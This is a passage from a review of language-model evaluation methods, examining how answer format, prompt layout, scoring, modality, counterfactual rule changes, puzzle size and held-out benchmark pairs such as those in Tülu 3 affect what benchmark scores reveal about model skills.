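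The matched items show that whether a model can find the right answer depends on the format. They cannot show why, because open and multiple-choice questions differ in how they are presented, answered and scored. The gain from training may have come partly from familiarity with the format, but practice with open questions could also improve recall itself.

### Answer letters and natural continuations

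Evaluators can collect answers to multiple-choice questions in different ways. One is to list the options in the prompt and see which letter the model assigns the highest probability. Another is to leave the options out and calculate the probability the model assigns to each one as a continuation of the prompt, adjusting for length. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung et al., 2026) compares the two methods on eight benchmarks with 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The table gives the average scores without worked examples in the prompt.

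| Benchmark | Kind of task | Letters | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional questions | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Science facts and reasoning | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choose how a scene continues | 34.4% | 70.8% |
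| PIQA | Complete a practical task | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | Fill a gap that depends on context | 58.1% | 65.6% |

HellaSwag has four options, so 34.4% is not far above chance. An evaluator who used only the letter format might have concluded that these models were poor at predicting what happens next in an everyday scene.

Lee and colleagues suggest that continuations suit HellaSwag because models learn by predicting how text continues. That is plausible, though the comparison does not test it. Part of the gap on the science benchmarks has a simpler explanation, which is that a model that cannot see the options is missing information. It cannot compare them, and a question like "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" makes little sense without them. The two versions are therefore not strictly matched.

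Including up to ten worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps but often did not close them. The narrowing came mostly from higher scores in the format that suited the task less. The narrowing is some evidence for task familiarity, since examples show the model what the format requires, but they also give it information about the task.

Lee and colleagues also tried to pick the better format for each question. They labelled some questions by hand, choosing the continuation format when an option would complete the question as a natural sentence, and trained a small classifier on the labels. These judgements of what was natural were a poor guide to which format worked better. The classifier's choices usually gave lower scores than using the better format for the whole benchmark, by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA.

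A classifier trained on the models' own successes did much better, with average gains of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that a fixed format hides some of what models can do. However, the classifier's input included the position of the correct answer. If a model always answers "A", a classifier that knows the correct position can choose the letter format when A is right and the other format otherwise, which raises the score even if the model has no hidden ability. The gains are therefore weak evidence for that conclusion, although the results in the table above do not have this problem.

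### Prompt layout and scoring

Smaller changes of format are less likely to add a demand to the task. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only capital letters, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of options. One version of a prompt might have "Passage:" where another has "PASSAGE" followed by a dash. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, which is the best layout's score minus the worst's.

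The largest spread between layouts was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023. The median spread was 7.5 points, which is a better guide to the usual effect and still enough to change a comparison. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one layout, it trailed by at least two in another about 14% of the time. These are format effects on almost any definition, because a colon in the prompt isn't part of the skill of classifying text.

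Later work traced part of the effect to the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates. On multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared the usual method, which uses the probability the model assigns to each option, with having the model write an answer and another language model judge it. They then measured how similar the models' rankings were across templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For four open models, switching to the judge raised the average similarity from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, where much of the instability remained.

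Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of rigid scoring. Their results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, support this, because the scoring program could recognise equivalent formulas and rankings were already stable at 0.96 without a judge. But on the multiple-choice benchmarks, they both added a judge and let the models write an answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of scoring from the effect of the required response format.

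Average scores can also stay stable while the correctness of individual answers changes with the template. Human markers judged answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and their verdict was the same under all twelve templates for only 73% of the questions overall and 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence of stability, which seems fair for ranking models, since gains on some questions offset losses on others. But the verdict changed with the template on about a quarter of the questions, which is a concern for anyone who wants to know whether a model can reach a particular answer.

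Letting models write their answers does not always raise the score either. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports scores from both methods on a set of cybersecurity questions. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7% when the model wrote its answer. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with the first method and 85.9% with the second. Gemma-4 therefore leads by 27 points or trails by 40 depending on the method, so a ranking based on either alone would be unreliable.

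### Close variants within one format

A model can also be inconsistent when the format hardly changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. The variants are meant to need the same skill at the same level of difficulty, but they are not strictly matched items because the correct answer may change.

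Kelly and colleagues also use the terms pass@4 and pass^4, but to count repeated attempts at a question rather than formats. Their strictest measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on the strict measure, averaging 85.8%.

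Some of that drop is arithmetic, because any single error fails the whole family. But the errors were also concentrated in certain questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors were random, it would have got sixteen in a row right only 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors came from a few questions that it failed nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

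Kelly and colleagues think these failures rarely reflect a missing skill. The top models solved at least one question in practically every family, and failing one question was only weakly related to failing the others. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a strict score of 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures within a family were unrelated. But one success in sixteen attempts is weak evidence of a skill, and the models tended to fail the same question in a family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed a particular question, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together produced 11 failures. That question was probably harder in some way that the researchers' checks did not catch.

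One language model classified about 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, and a second model put the share at 72%. One would expect many such errors because 58% of the questions include pictures, but the nine best models' strict scores also ranged from 83% to 97% on families with text alone and from 64% to 89% on families with pictures. More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at low effort instead of high, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and by only 3 on visual ones.

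Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks. Selection can also distort a comparison in the other direction. In *Linguini*, Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues (2024) rewrote 16 linguistics olympiad puzzles, which contain all the information needed to solve them, in other alphabets. The average score of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, fell from 86% in the Latin alphabet to between 39% and 65% in the four others. But the team had picked puzzles on which the model scored at least 75% in the Latin alphabet, when its overall score was only 24%. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the score might have fallen on a second run even in the same alphabet. A fair comparison requires choosing the questions before looking at the scores in any format.

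### The same puzzle as text and as an image

Switching between text and images is a larger change of format, and models handle it badly. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same information presented as text, an image or a mixture of both. None answered consistently across the three formats, even after the researchers allowed for errors in reading text from images. The colour and resolution of the image affected the results, but the font did not.

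*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) poses the same questions in text and in pictures. It uses four fields that already have a standard notation for each, because a picture of a sentence is an odd thing to reason from. A chess position, for example, can be a string of characters or a diagram. The 21 models tested often scored lower on pictures, and their answers to the two versions agreed relatively rarely. The errors came partly from misread pictures and partly from the way software splits unusual text notation into pieces for the model.

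The gap is especially large on puzzles in the style of ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Evaluators usually give models the grids as rows of digits, with a number for each colour. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that replacing the digits with pictures lowered scores. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measured the drop on 480 simpler puzzles of this type. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of them as text and 5.6% as images, while people solved 73% as images.

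In both versions, o3 had to give its answer as a grid of digits, so the image version also required it to convert a picture into numbers. The models often got the size of the grid wrong. When o3 could run Python code, which let it process the image with other software, its score rose to 29.2%. The results therefore don't show that o3 could reason about digits but not about shapes.

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate perception from reasoning. They had a model describe each picture in words, then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. The model described the pictures one at a time so that the descriptions could not give away the rule. GPT-4o's score on a small set of ARC-style puzzles rose from 8% to 20%. On a different test, about which objects make a board light up, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% alone,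 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%, so most of the difference between the two models on that test came from perception.

Wang and colleagues also read through the models' working and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. Better vision would probably fix fewer failures than that, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Perception comes before reasoning, so a model that misread a picture and would also have missed the rule counts only as a failure of perception. Writing descriptions also gives a model more working, which may help for reasons other than better perception. GPT-4o still failed four out of five of the small puzzles when given the descriptions.

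Beger and colleagues also looked for the cause, by asking models for the rule as well as the finished grid. With images and Python, o3 stated the rule the puzzle's designers intended on 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The grid scores therefore understate how often the models identified the intended rule.

With text, by contrast, accuracy overstated how often models found the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples through an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. Those numbers were arbitrary labels that appeared only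 in the text version of the puzzle, so the image version did not offer this pattern.

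## Changing the rules or the presentation of a problem

Matched items have the same correct answer in every format, so a model that has memorised the answer may pass them all. Evaluators can guard against this by changing the problem so that the old answer is wrong but a general method still works. A model that fails the changed problem may have learned only the familiar case, but the change may also have made the problem harder. Most disputes over these tests are about which explanation is correct.

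### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "counterfactual tasks" for problems that change the usual rules, and built eleven of them. They describe a task as a function of the question and the background rules that people usually take for granted. For example, people usually read "27 + 62" in base 10, where the answer is 89.

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 27 and 62, the solver first adds 7 and 2 to get nine, which is 10 in base 9, then writes 0 and carries 1. Adding 2, 6 and the carried 1 gives nine again, so the answer is 100. In base 10, 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9², which confirms the answer. This is the method children learn for base 10, except that the solver carries at nine instead of ten.

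The other tasks follow the same plan. Each comes with a comprehension check that is much easier than the task itself.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next whole number |
| Running Python programs | The first item in a list is number 0 | The first item is number 1 | Look up one item in a list |
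| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swap places | Say where those pieces start |
| Recalling a note from a famous tune | The tune's usual key | Another key | Name a note in the new key's scale |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Upside down or rotated | Add a line at the top of the picture |

Wu and colleagues tested four models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 solved over 95% of the sums in base 10 and under 20% in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*. On the other tasks, the models also did clearly worse under the changed rules than under the usual ones, though usually better than chance. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap for addition, but it remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16.

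GPT-4 passed most of the comprehension checks, so it had apparently understood the new rules, but it did not always apply them fully. When Wu and colleagues asked it to draw a house or a penguin upside down with a line at the top, it put the line, the easy part of the picture, where the flip required but left the object upright.

A changed task can be harder than the original even for a model that has understood the rule. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that a musician might recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose the note, which adds a step. They suggest that people would also do worse on the changed tasks under time pressure, but did not test this.

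Comparing the changed bases with one another avoids much of this problem. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Exposure in training explains this order well, but difficulty doesn't, because one would expect base 16, which needs six extra digits written as letters, to be harder than base 9. Similarly, of the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 scored best on chords in the only one that guitarists often use.

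Wu and colleagues think a general method and memorised cases can both contribute to the same score. Models that did well under the usual rules mostly did well under the changed ones too, and problems that were harder in one version tended to be harder in the other.

### Letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet

The longest dispute over a counterfactual task concerns the letter puzzles mentioned earlier. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles, and took this as a sign that analogical reasoning had emerged in the model. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that the puzzles might resemble GPT-3's training text. When they scrambled the alphabet, or made letters shift by two places instead of one, GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types.

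Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the test more systematic. They wrote seven alphabets for each of four degrees of scrambling, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and further alphabets made of symbols. The prompt always listed the alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's scores stayed about level as the alphabet became stranger, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. The more complicated puzzles were less informative because everyone did badly on them, with people scoring only 26% on the hardest.

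To check comprehension, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came just after or before a given one in the new alphabet. Where letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models had understood the alphabets and failed for another reason.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested whether the need to count positions could explain the failures. They gave puzzles in Hodel and West's alphabet to GPT-4 under several conditions:

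- With no help, it solved 21.7%.
- When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people.
- When it had the code tool but an instruction not to use it, it solved 22.5%.
- When it could write out its reasoning but not run code, it did better than with no help but still worse than people.

GPT-4 also had to say how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, for distances from −2 to 2. It was right 10.8% of the time, less than the 20% expected from guessing among those five numbers.

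In one of their puzzles, the alphabet began x y l k w b f z t, and the example turned "q a h v" into "q a h m". GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the positions of these letters, which were 12, 13, 14 and 15 before the change and 12, 13, 14 and 17 after it. It inferred that the last letter moves forward two places. It then applied this rule to "k w b f", replacing f (position 6) with t (position 8) to get "k w b t". Nobody had told it to use code or to look at positions.

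In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the same paper, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with a distance of one place and 30 of 60 with a distance of two. It failed nine of the ten that asked it to extend a sequence by two places, and did not use code to measure the distance in any of those nine. Its results on a newly invented alphabet were nearly identical, so it had probably not memorised the puzzles.

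Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that solving the puzzles requires knowing the letters' numerical positions. They argue that a solver can find what follows f just by looking at the list, without knowing that f is the seventh letter. They add that the inventors of these puzzles deliberately left arithmetic out of them. Webb and colleagues see turning a strange problem into a familiar one as itself a normal use of analogy, and GPT-4 did this without being told to.

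The experiment with code cannot show whether GPT-4's weakness was counting or handling unfamiliar sequences, because code should help in either case. Using code to look up positions in the strange alphabet does the counting for GPT-4, but it also replaces that alphabet with 0, 1, 2, 3, a very familiar sequence.

The question about distances is better evidence for Webb and colleagues, because it tests the suspected obstacle by itself. It also reveals a gap in Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check, which gives the model a relation ("next letter") to apply, whereas in the puzzle the model must first discover the relation from two strings. GPT-4 could evidently apply a given relation but fail to discover one, though the two teams used different alphabets and different versions of GPT-4. As with counting, whether discovering the relation is an extra demand depends on the definition of analogy.

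The failure has nearly disappeared in the best recent models. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 puzzles in a scrambled alphabet and mentions no code tool in its set-up.

| Model | Distance of one place | Distance of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
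| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% at a distance of two places, and only GLM-5.3 scored lower. Even at low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the puzzles with a distance of one place. Whether GPT-4 struggled with counting or with the unfamiliarity of the puzzles, that difficulty no longer prevents a model like GPT-5.4 from solving most of them. However, the newer models may have seen the puzzles in training, because the puzzles have been public for years and Long and colleagues used a single alphabet.

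The low scores should also be read with caution. Many came from puzzles in which the solver must repair a faulty sequence, where Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7% at a distance of two places. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten such puzzles in the 2024 preprint, but each of its answers followed a rule that fitted the example, though not the intended one. Sorting puzzles have the same ambiguity. If "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the rule may be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. Long and colleagues accepted only the answer in the key, so some of the answers they marked wrong may have been reasonable.

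### Tower of Hanoi and the size of a problem

An evaluator can also keep the rules and enlarge the problem. A solver with a general method should still be able to use it, although the work gets longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and ordinary models for comparison.

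In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, one moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves *M* therefore follows

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1, and so *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

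Ten discs need 1,023 moves. The models had to list every one, and a program checked the list.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall at seven or eight and soon dropped close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

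*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, blames the design of the test and argues, among other things, that long answers run into output limits. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The table applies that estimate and also shows the chance of a perfect list if the model has a fixed probability of getting each move right.

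| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | No mistakes, at 99% per move | No mistakes, at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0% | about 0% |

Claude had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so the list of moves for 13 discs would not fit, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs from a revised version of the paper. But the limit can't explain a breakdown at eight discs, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models stop early although they could continue, and cites an output that gave keeping the answer short as the reason for stopping. That may explain some failures but not illegal moves, and with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

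As the last two columns show, a sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has run out of reasoning ability. A model that gets 99% of moves right would go from 73% success with five discs to 8% with eight, using the same method. But a steady error rate doesn't explain all the data. If the rate were steady, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves whatever the size of the puzzle, yet Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs and failed before move 50 with twelve.

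Planning does not seem to have been the main obstacle. When Shojaee and colleagues put the full method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of a failure in execution. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves with seven discs and then placed disc 5 on top of disc 3. It continued to make illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the solution requires at least 127.

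Lawsen asked models to write a computer program that prints the moves instead of listing the moves themselves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did very well with 15 discs in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could have worked it out, because the program is a standard exercise and, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, probably appears in the models' training data. The new format therefore also let the models rely more on memory. Shojaee and colleagues count executing many steps reliably as part of reasoning, whereas Lawsen compares it to typing.

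Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried a less drastic change with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of a single answer does not fully explain the failures. But their version also adds a demand, because a model that starts from the middle of the puzzle has to work out which stage of the method it has reached. One mistake at any stage still ruins the attempt.

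River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, had a more basic fault, because models were scored as failing versions that have no solution. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger groups, but it cannot get six or more pairs across under these rules. They removed the unsolvable puzzles from the revised version and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although three pairs can cross in only 11 moves.

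The re-test suggests that this earlier failure was partly specific to the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size that Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs. With a four-person boat, it could bring 100 pairs across. This takes 197 crossings, but they follow a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, until everyone is over. The hard cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, since a model that can list 197 repetitive moves may still fail at a much shorter puzzle that allows few routes.

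Blocks World asks the solver to rearrange stacks of blocks. The prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, but the scoring program accepted any list of moves that worked. Finding the shortest solution is far harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instruction attempted a harder problem than the one being scored. None of these re-tests covers the leading models of 2026, so they provide little evidence about where current models would fail.

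### Mathematics problems in altered form

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates. According to *LPDS* (2026), the templates keep the steps of the solution but vary names, numbers and other details. Changes to mathematics problems seemed to reduce accuracy sharply. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a drop of up to 65% from adding a single clause and, in another study, a drop of over 30% from merely reordering the information.

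That paper then tested newer models on the same 100 problems. Only the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell sharply when the text contained distracting information, and the stronger models handled most changes of wording and layout. Small open models still lose accuracy. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters all did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, even after extra training in logical relationships had raised their scores to 78–80%.

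Writing code helped GPT-4 with the letter puzzles, but it is less useful here. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method in which the model writes a program for each problem was the least robust to changed names and numbers. A likely reason is that modern models no longer need help with the arithmetic, and a program based on a misread problem still calculates the wrong answer.

More unusual presentations still lower models' scores. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) took problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and altered their presentation in 13 ways, some of which distort the text or encode it visually. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Open models' scores also fell a lot, and some models, including Qwen3, scored zero on certain distortions. Replacing words with synonyms did little to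 lower any model's score.

The paper concludes that the open models' reasoning is too closely fitted to standard text. That may be true, but a model has to decode a distorted problem before it can do any mathematics, so we would also expect a score of zero from a model that was excellent at mathematics but could not read the question.

### When a change adds a new demand

Failure on a changed problem is evidence that a model lacks the original skill only if that skill and an understanding of the change are enough to solve it. A comprehension check tests whether the model understands the change, but not whether it can carry out extra steps, hold more in memory or discover a relation that the check reveals.

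Adding 27 and 62 in base 9 takes about four steps: two column sums and two decisions about carrying. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of such sums right. It could therefore score 95% on a one-step check and still get about a fifth of the sums wrong through slips alone. GPT-4 scored under 20%, which would require each of the four steps to succeed less than 67% of the time, so a few slips are not enough to explain the drop.

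Evaluators can do better by testing the new demand alone, as Webb and colleagues did with distances between letters. For the distorted competition problems, they could ask the model to restore the original text without solving the problem. For Tower of Hanoi, they could show a position and ask for the next move. If the model fails this separate test, its failure on the full problem is weak evidence about the original skill. If it passes, the added demand is a less likely explanation for that failure, though combining the two parts may still be harder than doing either alone.

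Comparing models with people is a common alternative, but it can mislead. Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits in which the solver fills a blank by finding the pattern in the rows and columns. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed the scores of people or models. Moving the blank from the last cell to a random one did not lower people's scores, which went from 72% to 77%, but GPT-4 fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 had correctly identified the blank in all nine trials of a comprehension check, and the task does not involve counting along an alphabet.

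This may be a case of a narrow skill, but moving the blank may also have made the task harder for the model. A language model produces text from left to right. If the blank comes last, the model only has to continue the text, as it did in training, but if the blank is in the middle, it has to give an answer that belongs earlier in the text. People can look back and forth across the grid, so the two versions are almost the same task for them. Their steady scores show that the change added little difficulty for people, but not that it added none for the model.

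## Holding out whole benchmarks for the same skill

Using two existing benchmarks for the same skill takes less work than designing altered problems and defending each alteration. While building a model, developers compare many versions and keep the choices that raise its scores. After enough choices, the scores may have risen more than the skills behind them, even if no test question entered the training data. Developers can check for this by using one benchmark to guide their choices and keeping the other as a held-out suite.

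### Kinds of task that training left out

Early studies held out entire kinds of task from training. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension. They trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters to follow written instructions on all clusters but one, tested it on the remaining cluster, and repeated this for other clusters. The resulting FLAN models beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports a similar experiment with a model called T0, which matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

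It is hard to say what counts as a different kind of task. Some earlier work called a task unseen if the same dataset was absent from training. Wei and colleagues required the task's whole cluster to be absent, but two clusters can still be similar. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is much like judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so Wei and colleagues left both clusters out of training when they tested either.

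A new kind of task can also use a format seen in training. FLAN's classification tasks all ended with a list of the permitted answers, so the response format of a held-out classification task was already familiar. FLAN beat the same model without instruction training on only three of the seven tasks that took the form of an unfinished sentence or paragraph. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instructions adding little to a task that already looks like ordinary text prediction. If they are right, part of FLAN's gain on other tasks probably came from familiarity with the instruction format.

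### The benchmark pairs of Tülu 3

Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most detailed early case of pairing benchmarks by skill. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) listed the skills they wanted to improve: knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety. They chose development benchmarks for each skill and unseen benchmarks for all except safety, and did not look at the unseen scores while choosing data, training methods and settings.

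Lambert and colleagues also designed the two suites separately. Many of the development tests followed common practice and showed the model several worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation. The unseen tests were meant to resemble real use, so most of their prompts contained a plain instruction, a request for brief reasoning and directions for writing the final answer. They refined these prompts using the outputs of older models, so Tülu 3's own answers did not influence the design. Because the suites differ in both questions and format, a drop in score from the development suite to the unseen one may come from the new questions, the new format or both.

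The table gives one pair per skill for the 8-billion-parameter model. The first stage of training had the model imitate example answers, the second used pairs of better and worse answers, and the last was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

| Skill | Development benchmark | After first stage | After last stage | Unseen benchmark | After first stage | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
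| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 | 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | 67.9 | 66.0 | AGIEval | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 | 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | BigCodeBench | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 72.8 | 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 24.3 |

### Gaps in level and changes over training

The finished model scored 83.9% on HumanEval, which tests writing short Python functions, and 7.4% on BigCodeBench. This 76-point gap is weak evidence that its coding failed to transfer, because Lambert and colleagues used only the hard subset of BigCodeBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's tuned version of the same base model, had a similar gap, scoring 86.3% and 15.5%.

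Changes in score over training are more informative, because each benchmark's difficulty stays the same. In the logit formula given earlier, comparing two versions of a model on the same benchmark cancels the difficulty of the questions and the format, leaving the change in skill plus the change in familiarity.

The mathematics pair is the easiest to interpret because the 8B model started at almost the same level on both benchmarks. It then gained 12.2 points on MATH and 3.1 on DeepMind Mathematics, while the 70B model gained 9.3 and 0.1. In logits, the 8B model gained 0.52 on MATH and 0.14 on DeepMind Mathematics. If both benchmarks need the same skill, the difference of 0.38 is due to familiarity, but it could be a gain specific to MATH or a loss specific to DeepMind Mathematics.

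MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, the code that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. DeepMind Mathematics does not, but Lambert and colleagues suspect that the trained models tended to write LaTeX there too. This would cause such a loss, because it often interfered with the models' working, and it made the program that extracts the final answer fail. If they are right, the model's mathematics may have improved by more than the 3.1 points suggest.

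The scoring programs may have added to the difference. During development, Lambert and colleagues noticed that models often didn't follow MATH's required answer format, so they made its scoring program more flexible, which sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. They had adjusted the DeepMind Mathematics scoring program to suit older models, which may not have shared the habit of using LaTeX. Marking a sample of the answers by hand would show how much of the missing gain was due to scoring errors.

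The mathematics the model learned in the first stage did transfer. When Lambert and colleagues left the mathematics data out of that stage, the score fell by 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 on DeepMind Mathematics. So the narrow gains came from the later stages, where the developers also had more chances to select versions by their MATH scores.

The changes in coding are harder to interpret. Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages still improved performance on the harder unseen tests of reasoning and coding. On BigCodeBench, the 70B model rose from 12.2% to 21.6%, but the 8B model fell from 11.5% to 7.4%. The subset has only 148 problems, so the 8B model went from solving 17 to solving 11, a difference too small to show much.

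### Two prompts for one unseen benchmark

Before choosing a prompt for DeepMind Mathematics, Lambert and colleagues tried two on a dozen older models. The first gave worked examples adapted from tests of base models. The second asked for reasoning, explained the notation (powers should be written as "x\*\*2") and gave three sample answers for each type of problem.

| Model | Worked examples | Instructions and reasoning |
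|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.0% | 45.9% |
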